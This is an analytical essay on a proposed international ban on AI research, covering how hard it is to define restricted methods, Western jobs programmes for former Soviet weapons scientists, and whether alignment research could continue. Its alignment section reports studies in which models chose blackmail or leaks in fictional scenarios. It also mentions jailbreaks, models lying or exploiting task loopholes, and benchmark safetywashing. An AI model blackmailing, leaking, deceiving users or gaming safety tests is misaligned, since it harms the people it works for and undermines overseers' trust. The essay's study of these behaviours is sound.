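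*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites research in which an optimizer's gains could disappear if researchers adjusted its settings incorrectly for larger models. An official might dismiss Muon as a small, fading improvement based on Wen and colleagues' findings, or ban it based on the other comparison.

Muon had another advantage in larger tests. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that AdamW became unstable when developers increased the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, while Muon was less affected. Large batches let more chips work at once. One test trained a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active at a time, on a trillion pieces of text. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter for each piece of text, that took about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

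Under the draft treaty, a run of that size could use only methods on the approved list, so testing whether an unlisted method was safe to list would require an exception. Without such tests, officials would have to guess. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. A researcher would probably discard such a method after a small test, and an official would have no reason to restrict it.

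### Knowledge that is already public

No treaty can recall the textbooks, papers and code that people already have, and downloaded models are just as hard to recover. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. They accept that governments cannot stop people from using those whose weights are public.

The draft limits further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP. Anyone could keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and by the drafters' figures, these would reach that limit in about ten weeks. Training above 10²² FLOP would need approval, but inspectors could enforce this only if they knew about the training.

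A ban could still cover results that nobody has found yet and methods that companies have found but not published. Scher proposes protecting those company secrets, which might leave outsiders several months behind the frontier. He warns that these secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

Deciding what counts as new would also be difficult. The Muon optimizer was new in 2024, but its central calculation was about fifty years old. If a researcher combined two published methods and training became much cheaper, the combination would probably be Restricted even though each method alone was unrestricted. An author might have to withhold a sentence recommending the combination.

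### AI systems that rediscover methods

Restricting new results works only if people would have trouble finding them again. AI systems made that much less likely in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI.

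According to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need, so it belongs to the same branch of mathematics as the search for faster matrix multiplication. Two companies' systems solved it at nearly the same time, which suggests that withholding one system's discovery may not prevent another system from making it for long.

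These results are stronger evidence about mathematics than about AI training. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so an AI system can find out whether its proof is correct without training a new model. Testing whether an optimizer works on a large model requires training a large model with it. Under a ban, AI systems could propose thousands of optimizers and still lack the chips to find out which works best.

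Some AI methods, however, are almost as easy to check as proofs. Many of the innovations that Barnett found to need almost no computation were faster ways to do mathematically equivalent calculations. Researchers can check these by confirming that the answer is the same and timing the program. AI systems would probably rediscover such methods first. They include FlashAttention and faster matrix multiplication, whose status under the draft treaty is among the least clear.

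Scher suggests that future models could be made worse at AI research by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data and requiring low scores on tests of research skill. He notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and the plan would come too late for models that already exist. If those models were dangerous, governments would have to monitor their use, as Barnett also argues.

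A monitoring program would need the same boundary between prohibited AI research and ordinary mathematics that a human official would. It might detect a request for a faster matrix calculation but be unable to determine whether it came from an engineer or a secret AI laboratory. Anthropic's safeguards against code-breaking had the same difficulty with number theory.

### Does a ban need an exact boundary?

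Supporters can reply that an inexact ban may be enough. Advanced AI research depends on salaries, investors, conferences and large experiments, and a government can cut off most of these without classifying every theorem. A funding agency can refuse a proposal because it looks too close to prohibited research. Companies would be cautious for the same reason, and students would choose subjects that offered jobs. Researchers who were unsure could ask the Research Controls division, which the draft requires to answer questions about the boundary.

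Limits on computation would also make many of a regulator's mistakes less serious. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model of AI progress in which even a sudden improvement in algorithms brings limited gains in capability until developers have enough computation to use it. A regulator who wrongly allowed a paper on a new optimizer would then have time to correct the mistake before anyone could make full use of the optimizer.

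This is a good argument for refusing grants and large training runs, but a weaker one for criminal penalties. Article IX requires penalties strong enough to deter people, without saying whether they must be criminal, and Scher thinks they could plausibly include prison. Researchers who might go to prison need to know in advance what the law forbids, whereas those who lose a grant because of a vague rule can work on something else. Vague rules would also deter harmless work in statistics and numerical computing, and Scher accepts that even well-meaning governments could damage legitimate research this way.

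An inexact boundary also suits a temporary ban better than a permanent one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that better algorithms are likely, in the long run, to let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Some of those algorithms could come from research that remained legal. If everyone obeyed the ban, but work in unrestricted fields such as weather forecasting and pure mathematics still cut the computation needed for AI training by 5% a year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² after about 90 years. With a 10% annual cut, that would take about 44 years.

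## Jobs for former Soviet weapons scientists as a model for AI researchers

Thousands of specialists would lose their legal work under a ban on AI research, whatever its exact scope. Some might join a secret project or move to a country outside the treaty. Western governments had a similar fear about weapons scientists when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so they paid the scientists to do civilian research.

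### Weapons scientists without wages

Nobody knew exactly how many people were involved. Estimates in GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the office that audits US federal programmes for Congress, range from 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, plus thousands of junior staff. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*

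The Carnegie Endowment's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001) found that over 62% of employees in Russia's nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month and that 58% of the experts had taken second jobs. About 14% of the experts wanted to work abroad, and 6% were interested in moving "any place at all". One respondent said, "the main thing is that I should be paid money".

A few scientists looked for foreign employers. Igor Domaradskij, a former director at the Obolensk biological weapons institute, wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he was desperate for work (recounted in *Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology).

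### How the science centres paid people

In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. A similar centre in Kyiv followed. *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) explains that the Moscow centre could not fund anything until March 1994 because Russia's parliament, then in conflict with President Yeltsin, refused to consider the agreement. Scientists therefore got no help from it during the first two years of the crisis.

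Both centres worked in much the same way:

1. A team at a research institute proposed a civilian project. Its own government had to approve the project and certify which members were weapons scientists.
2. The centre sent the proposal to the donor countries. American officials checked its scientific merit and whether it could help anyone build weapons. They rejected a rocket for launching several satellites at once because it could also launch several warheads.
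3. The donors' representatives chose which projects to fund. Before one meeting in 2001, the State Department found 92 suitable proposals and paid for 31.
4. The centre paid the scientists' wages directly into their bank accounts, so the institutes' managers could not take a share.
5. The centre's staff visited each project at least once, interviewed scientists in private and checked their timesheets. Pentagon auditors examined a sample of projects.

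Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Their projects included cancer drugs, reactor safety and cleaning up pollution. By March 2001 the two centres had received $328.5 million for projects, almost half of it from the United States. The centres had employed about 21,000 senior scientists, between 28% and 70% of the total, depending on which estimate of the total is used.

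Most of this work was part-time. In 2000, three quarters of the senior scientists on US-funded projects worked on them for 100 days or fewer, and nearly half for 50 days or fewer. Fifty days' pay was still roughly what an average Russian worker earned in a year. The agreements did not stop Russian scientists from spending the rest of their time on nuclear weapons for their own government, and the centres had no right to ask how they spent it. Inspectors also had to give an institute 20 to 35 days' notice before a visit.

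### Two American programmes to create lasting jobs

The US Energy Department wanted to create permanent jobs as well. Its Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which began in 1994, brought together an American national laboratory, an American company and a former Soviet institute to develop a product. The company had to match the government's contribution in cash or in kind.

The Nuclear Cities Initiative of 1998 aimed to create jobs in the ten closed cities where the Soviet Union had designed and built its nuclear weapons. About 122,000 people worked in the cities' main nuclear enterprises, and Russian officials wanted 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) found that the programme had spent $15.9 million by the end of 2000, 70% of it in the United States. It employed about 370 people, mostly part-time, and Russian officials said most of the scientists among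 them still worked on weapons. About half of the projects, such as school exchanges and deliveries of medical equipment, were not meant to create jobs for weapons scientists. The programme ended in 2006, when the agreement with Russia expired.

The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* points out that the auditors examined the Nuclear Cities Initiative before anyone could reasonably have expected results. But it criticises the American programmes in general, arguing that several drifted from creating jobs to "engagement", meaning short research contracts, because contracts were easier to arrange and count. The programmes reported engaging tens of thousands of experts but created no more than a few thousand jobs.

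Some of the jobs were also a poor match for the scientists' skills. The Pentagon, which ran its own programme to convert weapons factories, tended to choose the lowest bidders as commercial partners, and many of them made simple consumer goods. One scientist compared this to asking the weapons designers at Los Alamos to make baby diapers. When few jobs appeared and American officials kept asking to visit the same secret sites, Russia's security services suspected spying.

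### Did the grants make scientists less willing to leave?

The best evidence that the grants worked comes from a survey by Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Livermore laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist. They hired a Russian polling company to interview 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. Half had received Western grants.

Ball and Gerber (2005) report in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* that about a fifth of the Russian scientists surveyed said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The figure was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among everyone else. Scientists with only Russian grants were more willing to go than those with Western ones. Those who had done weapons research were as willing as their colleagues.

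A gap of 13 percentage points between two groups of about 300 people is unlikely to be due to chance. But the donors awarded grants by competition, so the winners may already have had better prospects at home. The interviewers also told people that the survey was evaluating Western aid, which gave recipients a reason to say what the donors would like to hear.

The survey also missed the nuclear weapons designers who worried Western governments most, because the atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. Gerber and Ball (2008) add in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* that the interviewers had to replace 130 of the selected scientists, who were working abroad or far away. Some of the people most willing to move had therefore already left. Scientists who said they would consider a job in North Korea also might not have taken one.

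Even if the grants caused the whole difference, they would not have removed the danger. If the share fell from 25% to 12% among 30,000 scientists, 3,600 would still consider going. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the Los Alamos spy, could do the damage.

### The 2007 audit

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined whether the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention had reached the scientists it was meant for. The Energy Department said it had supported more than 16,770 scientists. The auditors found complete payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants. Of these, 54% had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they had received about $10 million of the $25 million in wages. In addition, 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were very unlikely to have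 worked on Soviet weapons.

Some weapons scientists may not have declared their past work, because the Russian and Ukrainian governments disliked the requirement to do so. The auditors also chose projects by judgement rather than at random, so the 54% may not hold for the whole programme. But the department could not show that the true figure was better. Its review had as many as ten stages, yet several of the organisations involved said they could not check a scientist's background, and the lists of participants changed after approval. The proposal for one project listed 27 people, but the project eventually paid 152.

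The department also claimed to have helped create 2,790 lasting private jobs. It relied on companies and institutes to report these numbers honestly and did not check them. It credited one Russian institute with 350 jobs, but officials there said they had employed only 160 people, most of them part-time.

Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them to recruit and keep young scientists, so the programme may have helped to keep weapons institutes going. Livermore officials defended including younger people by saying that older scientists can teach them how to make weapons. This is reasonable, but it would justify paying each new generation for as long as the institutes existed. The department had no plan for ending the programme, even though a senior Russian atomic official told the auditors that it was no longer relevant.

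### Russia's withdrawal

Russian officials began saying in 2006 that the Moscow centre's work was complete. According to Schweitzer (2012), the centre's first director, they said Russia could look after its own security and no longer needed foreign programmes that reached into its security establishment. President Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the centre in August 2010, and the Moscow office closed in July 2015.

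It is hard to tell how much the centre did to prevent an exodus, because Russia's economy began recovering in 1999 and would have kept many scientists at home anyway. The centre's low cost is in its favour. According to ISTC's *Fact Sheet*, Russia benefited from about $1.5 billion over two decades, or some $70 million a year.

The centre is now based in Astana, Kazakhstan, and has a broader purpose. It runs projects and training around the world to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, such as preparing hospitals in Southeast Asia for emergencies. It has become much smaller. In 2016, ISTC grants worth about $3.5 million went to 1,129 scientists. Russia has since accused it of helping to develop biological weapons. The centre denies this and says Russia approved the projects in question when it was a member.

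### What the Allies did with German scientists

Governments have also used force. In 1943 the US Army created the Alsos Mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe in search of a German atomic bomb. In April 1945 it dismantled a small experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch and captured several leading physicists.

From July 1945 to January 1946, the British held ten German scientists without charge at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. The prisoners included Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The Allies learned how far the German nuclear project had got and kept the scientists away from the Soviet Union.

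In April 1946 the occupying powers banned applied nuclear research in Germany, and West Germany remained under restrictions until 1955. This is one of the closest precedents for a ban on inquiry, and it seems to have worked. Heisenberg turned to subjects such as superconductivity and cosmic rays. But foreign armies governed the country, its laboratories were in ruins, and the ban was temporary.

The Americans wanted to use other Germans' skills. Under Operation Paperclip they brought about 1,600 scientists, engineers and technicians to the United States, and officials played down the Nazi pasts of some of them. Wernher von Braun's team had built the V-2 rocket for Germany, partly with slave labour. In America it built the Redstone, a missile that carried a nuclear warhead, and later the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The Soviet Union took more than 2,000 German specialists in October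 1946, mostly in a single night.

Taking scientists by force could also spread their knowledge further. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner, helped develop a uranium centrifuge in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, he rebuilt it at the University of Virginia, largely from memory, and European designers later built on his work.

A government enforcing an AI ban might be tempted to copy Operation Paperclip by gathering the best researchers in one place, paying them well and saying that this kept them from doing banned research. It would then have most of what it needed for a secret AI project of its own, and other countries would have good reason to suspect one.

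### What AI researchers earn

Because $20 a day was a lot of money to the weapons scientists, the science centres could compete for them. AI researchers are in a different position, as the table shows.

| Group | Pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Most employees in Russia's nuclear cities | Under $600 a year | Study published in 2001 |
| Senior weapons scientist, if working full-time on centre grants | $4,400 to $4,840 a year, tax free | 2001 |
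| Typical US software developer | About $133,000 a year | 2024 |
| Average OpenAI employee, company shares only | About $1.5 million a year | 2025 |

The figure for software developers is the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' median, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported the OpenAI figure. A few people can get far more. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

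A ban would lower these salaries, because companies could no longer profit from the work, and shares in AI companies would lose much of their value. The right comparison is therefore with the other jobs former AI researchers could get, which are good. Few would be in Domaradskij's position, because banks, hospitals, carmakers and ordinary software companies all employ people with their skills. American intelligence officials worried that Soviet biological weapons experts, by contrast, had skills with no civilian use.

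This makes a jobs programme less necessary, but also less effective. Someone who joins a secret project despite having a comfortable salary probably does so out of curiosity, ambition or conviction, or for an enormous sum. A research grant would do little to counter any of these. It might help most with people who care more about interesting work than money, if it paid them to work on a hard problem that the ban allowed.

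AI researchers would also be harder to find. Most of the people in the Nuclear Cities Initiative lived in fenced cities that their government controlled, and Russian institutes knew who worked for them. AI researchers live in ordinary cities and often change employers or countries. But many have published papers under their own names, so officials could check their experience more easily than the Energy Department could check a Russian scientist's.

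### Work that a ban would allow

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would let existing models keep running, so companies would still need engineers to maintain them and adapt them to particular tasks. Exceptions for larger training runs could create more work. In the version of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, these exceptions could cover self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and medicine if two thirds of the Executive Council agreed.

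The treaty would itself create jobs, because someone would have to read training code, inspect data centres and judge whether new methods are dangerous. Former AI developers would be the best qualified, but the number of posts would be limited. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has about 2,500 staff in total, while Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. Inspectors would also have to keep up with prohibited methods, which would make them attractive recruits for anyone planning to break the rules.

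Applied AI could probably employ many more people, but their work would stay close to the forbidden subject. The science centres had a similar problem with biology, where American officials often could not tell defensive from offensive research.

The permitted work would also preserve skills that might otherwise be lost as people retired. This would be useful during a temporary ban, because governments would want experienced people when it ended. Under a permanent ban, moving researchers into unrelated fields would be safer, but those jobs would appeal to them less, as the diaper comparison suggests.

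### The cost over several decades

The science centres paid senior scientists about five times the average Russian wage. Five times the average American wage is roughly $350,000. Paying that to 5,000 people would cost $1.75 billion a year, more than the $1.5 billion Russia received through the Moscow centre in two decades. Over thirty years, the total would exceed $50 billion.

Governments could afford these salaries. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together invested an average of more than $1.75 billion a week in 2025. But the ban would shrink the industry that produced this money, and voters might resent paying high salaries to people who could easily find other work. The Western donors of the 1990s could point to a frightening, visible crisis. After twenty quiet years, a finance minister would probably ask why the payments were still needed, as Russian officials did in 2006.

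The book's version of the treaty would fund its international agency through compulsory contributions, on a scale based on the one the United Nations uses. Members could also contribute voluntarily to alignment research and beneficial uses of safe AI. If jobs for former researchers depended on those voluntary contributions, they would be easy to cut.

A cheaper programme could pay for a few years of retraining and then stop, since most researchers would soon be able to support themselves. Governments could reserve long-term support for the people with the rarest skills. That would require a list of those people, which anyone running a secret project would want. Paying people because they are dangerous would also give others a reason to seem dangerous, and the 2007 audit suggests it would be hard to tell who really was.

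## Whether alignment research could continue under a research ban

Many of the researchers who lost their jobs under a ban could move into alignment research, which supporters of a ban want to succeed. But alignment researchers often study or train capable models, and some of their methods make models more useful. Banning all such methods would stop part of alignment research, while a broad exemption for alignment would allow some capability gains.

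### How training from human feedback made chatbots useful

The main example of this overlap is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way to train AI towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. A person compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Paul Christiano*, the training needed human feedback on less than 1% of what the figure did.

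Developers later applied the method to language models:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. People do this thousands of times.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If two scores differ by d, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 1 gives 73%.
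3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the original model helps to stop it from finding nonsense that happens to score well.

In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to make a version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, that followed instructions better. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a post from that time, noted that a model with 1.3 billion parameters now gave people the answers they wanted as well as one with 175 billion. The small model had not gained all of the large one's knowledge. But if training computation is proportional to the number of parameters, this is a 135-fold reduction in computation, equal to about four and a half years of progress at a threefold improvement per year.

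OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which was a huge commercial success. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended having worked on the method, but warned against treating all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. One commenter on the post guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Another replied that RLHF had added only a modest improvement and that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

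If the second view is right, a ban on RLHF in 2017 would hardly have delayed chatbots, but it would have deprived developers of a method they now use to make models refuse dangerous requests.

### How closely safety scores track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap by comparing 26 chat models' scores on safety and capability tests. They combined twelve capability tests into one score for each model, then checked whether safety tests ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% the reverse, and zero no relation. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

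| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| It understands long passages (used in research on overseeing stronger models) | QuALITY | 89% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| It recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| It resists jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
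| It does not just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety tests they studied mostly tracked how capable a model was. A company could raise its scores on those tests by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. Officials enforcing a research ban therefore could not rely on such scores to decide which projects deserved an exemption.

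However, the correlations apply to the tests, not necessarily to every project that uses them. A model that reads better will score higher on QuALITY even if no one has learned to supervise it. The study also left out interpretability, which examines what happens inside a model, because that field had no well-established tests.

Later studies, which mostly test how models behave, have found weaker links. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between general ability and safety (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tested ten models in ten languages, found that attacks succeeded less often where a model's general accuracy was higher, with a correlation of −0.47. Removing the average for each model and language shrank this to −0.03.

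In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge were better at ordinary customer service tasks. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the more knowledgeable ones were also somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, but that link mostly disappeared in a larger group of 40. Models from different developers differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. This suggests that developers can make a model safer without making it more capable, though it does not prove that their methods caused the differences.

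### Six kinds of alignment research under the draft treaty

MIRI's November 2025 draft restricts training methods that would significantly raise general capability or dramatically cut the computation needed. The table applies that wording to six kinds of alignment research.

| Research | Does it need new large models? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | No | Free |
| Training from feedback | No, it can use existing ones | Free for small improvements, Controlled or Banned for large ones |
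| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | No, except to learn what larger models can do | Free |
| Robustness | No | Free |
| Oversight of stronger models by weaker ones | Not for early experiments, but yes for a realistic test | Unclear, and possibly Banned if it works well |
| Mathematical theory of agents | No | Free, unless it would materially advance towards superintelligence |

Interpretability researchers could work for years on models that people have already downloaded. Their main legal risk would be that an explanation of how a model learns might accidentally suggest a cheaper way to train one.

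Of the six, training from feedback is closest to what the treaty is meant to stop. A new method that saved as much computation as InstructGPT would surely count as dramatic. The stricter version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* names reinforcement learning algorithms among the methods it covers, so nearly every useful refinement of RLHF would be Restricted under it. Researchers could still apply published methods to existing models. With 16 H100 chips, they could train for about a week before needing approval.

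People who test models for dangerous capabilities would have more freedom, because the draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting. They could search for prompts that bring out a model's hidden skills. But Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. Even this permitted research could make existing models more dangerous.

Robustness research, such as work on resisting jailbreaks, would probably cause few disputes. Existing models still fail robustness tests, and Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks.

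Research on oversight is harder to classify. RLHF depends on people recognising a good answer, which they may be unable to do once a model's knowledge far exceeds their own. Researchers can simulate this problem by using a small existing model to supervise a larger one. But developers would also need to solve it to train models far beyond human ability. Ren and colleagues therefore count the argument that the whole field is late-stage capabilities research among the intuitive arguments they consider unreliable. A method that worked well could fall under the treaty's ban on improvements "toward superintelligent performance". The ban might therefore stop the research people would need most if anyone built a superintelligence.

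Theorists who study how an ideal agent would reason need only pen and paper. The November draft would probably not restrict their work, but the book's version restricts all research into AI paradigms other than machine learning, which could include a general theory of planning.

### Would a halt help the field or starve it?

Scher and colleagues want a long halt because they think alignment is probably a hard problem and that the field has made little progress. They argue that developers have not solved even much easier problems, such as preventing jailbreaks and stopping current models from exploiting loopholes in their tasks or lying to users. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be long enough.

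*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument for restraint. If AI development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models, so they make less progress before the next one arrives. This is a good reason to slow down, but a weaker reason to freeze development completely. Under a freeze, researchers would have unlimited time with one generation but no access to the next, and eventually another year with the same models would teach them little.

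In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause. In her view, alignment improves through a feedback loop in which researchers see how a model misbehaves, correct it and try again with a better one. A pause would have left them testing ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could already align "pretty well".

Belrose compared a pause to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study. They worked on theory and toy experiments, and she thinks little of that work proved useful. She also described alignment and capabilities as "almost inseparable", so in her view a ban on either might prevent the other from flourishing.

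That comparison is weaker now than it was in 2023. Researchers under a ban would have dozens of large models to study, and those models misbehave in ways nobody fully understands. In Wang and colleagues' fictional scenarios, Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, while o3-mini did so in 1%. Researchers can investigate that difference without training a larger model. One commenter on Belrose's essay noted that several others had already questioned whether alignment research needs larger models.

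Belrose also warned that lifting a pause could cause a sudden jump in capability, leaving researchers little time to correct mistakes. If chips kept improving at the rate she cited, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years. She assumed that governments would not restrict hardware research or agree on a worldwide pause. MIRI's draft treaty is meant to do both, so her objection applies only if the treaty fails to control chips or leaves out important countries.

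*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 post, describes a pause as fairly likely after a series of AI incidents, including a hack of the company Hugging Face. Its author had supported a pause but became "more wary" of one after talking to a contributor at Anima Labs.

Belrose and MIRI disagree mainly about whether working on weaker models can prepare researchers for stronger ones. Belrose expects capabilities to grow gradually by default, so that each generation gives useful practice for the next. MIRI's Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure. But if they are right, researchers could not observe those problems in existing models during a halt and would have to rely more on theory, which Belrose says has already failed.

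Researchers would meet the hardest alignment problems for the first time after the ban. Scher and colleagues' plan to resume development through a single monitored project would partly address this, because researchers would be better prepared and would not be racing a competitor.

### Could AI systems do the research?

Some people expect AI to do much of the alignment research. Automating this research was the goal of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company has since disbanded, and is a main focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. A freeze would limit this approach to models that already exist.

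Scher and colleagues doubt that the plan would work even without a freeze. The first systems able to do such research might not be good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. People would also have to trust the systems' work, or be able to get useful results from systems they did not trust.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that automation could speed up both capabilities and safety research, but that safety may benefit less because it is harder to measure. An AI system can test whether a change made training cheaper more easily than it can test whether a model will behave well in a situation nobody has tried.

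This difference supports halting capabilities research while letting existing models continue with safety work, which the draft treaty would allow. A later freeze would leave researchers with better AI assistants, but secret projects would have them too. Inspectors would also need to tell which kind of research each system was doing, and some experiments would serve both purposes.

### Exemptions, licensed laboratories and closed results

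The draft treaty's exemptions offer alignment researchers limited help. Article IV allows larger training runs for "safety evaluations" and other activities that the Director-General considers safe, but in the November version either the United States or China can veto an exemption. Article VIII's exemption for specific applications does not mention alignment. An alignment project would therefore be legal only if it fell outside the definition of Restricted Research or if officials classified it as Controlled.

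The drafters could explicitly exempt alignment research, but many researchers would then have a reason to describe their work as alignment. Ren and colleagues say that some already do this to win grants, and that companies do it to look responsible. Under a ban, a project's legality could depend on that label. Officials could ask for evidence that a method improved safety more than capability, for instance by applying it to a fixed model and measuring both. But the experiment might be Restricted, so officials would have to allow it before they knew whether the method met that test.

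Governments might also want to restrict some alignment research because it could be misused. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that methods for controlling AI behaviour precisely can also help people misuse AI, and recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) shares the concern but opposes halting the research. It argues that poor alignment has already contributed to suicides and would do more harm as AI systems act with less supervision.

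Licensed laboratories would avoid some of these problems. The treaty's Controlled category could work like a licence, letting researchers continue if officials could monitor their work and review the results. Rival countries might run such laboratories together. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by scientists from several countries, notes that competitors share some interests in safety. It divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring them after release. Assessment and monitoring would suit a licensed laboratory best because they need little new model training.

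Belrose predicted that requiring government approval would slow safety research substantially, just as she believes it slows medical research. If approval took 90 days, the usual limit for national reviews of risky pathogen research in the US, a team that needed each result to plan the next experiment could run at most four a year. Officials could avoid this by approving whole programmes, but would then have less control over individual experiments. A licensed laboratory would also bring together experts, chips and methods for controlling stronger models, all useful to a government that decided to leave the treaty.

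Closed publication would let researchers share sensitive results only with approved colleagues. This would make mistakes harder to find, which is a particular problem in alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have to show that nobody can make a system do certain things, whereas capabilities researchers have to show what it can do. If a system behaves well in 99.9% of tests, researchers learn more about whether it is safe from the other 0.1%. Finding such failures takes many people with different ideas about where to look.

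Suppose each independent team has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw in a safety method. Five approved teams would together have a 41% chance of finding it, while fifty teams would have a 99.5% chance. The real difference would probably be smaller, because many teams would try the same things.

For example, Wang and colleagues, who describe themselves as independent researchers, examined R-Judge, a public test in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and labels them safe or unsafe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

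They also corrected an error of their own, an early finding that models better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed less likely to refuse harmful tasks. The pattern appeared in their first seven models but vanished when they tested 18. If only a few laboratories had had access to the tests and models, both errors might have lasted longer.

Governments could limit the harm to alignment research by publishing safety claims, tests and failures while withholding training methods. This would work fairly well for robustness and dangerous capabilities, because outsiders can attack a model without knowing how its developers trained it. It would work less well for training from feedback, because other researchers need to check the method itself.

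### Paying for alignment research under a permanent ban

Under MIRI's plan, governments would have a reason to fund alignment research, because progress on alignment is one of the conditions for lifting the ban. The November version's budget rules omit the voluntary contributions included in the book, although its appendix recommends that governments start funding safety research now.

Under a permanent ban, governments would have less reason to fund research on controlling superintelligence. They would still need to make existing models reliable and prevent misuse, and interpretability might help inspectors tell what a suspicious model could do. This work would support a smaller field focused on today's systems.

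Research on superintelligence would mainly be insurance in case the ban failed. If a secret project came close to success, governments would have little time to train alignment researchers, so they would need to keep some employed throughout the ban. That might be worth the money if the ban were reasonably likely to fail. But the researchers could go their whole careers without testing their ideas on the systems they were preparing for, which would give talented students good reason to choose another subject.

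Supporters of a permanent ban might even oppose the funding, because a convincing solution to alignment would remove one of the main reasons for the ban.
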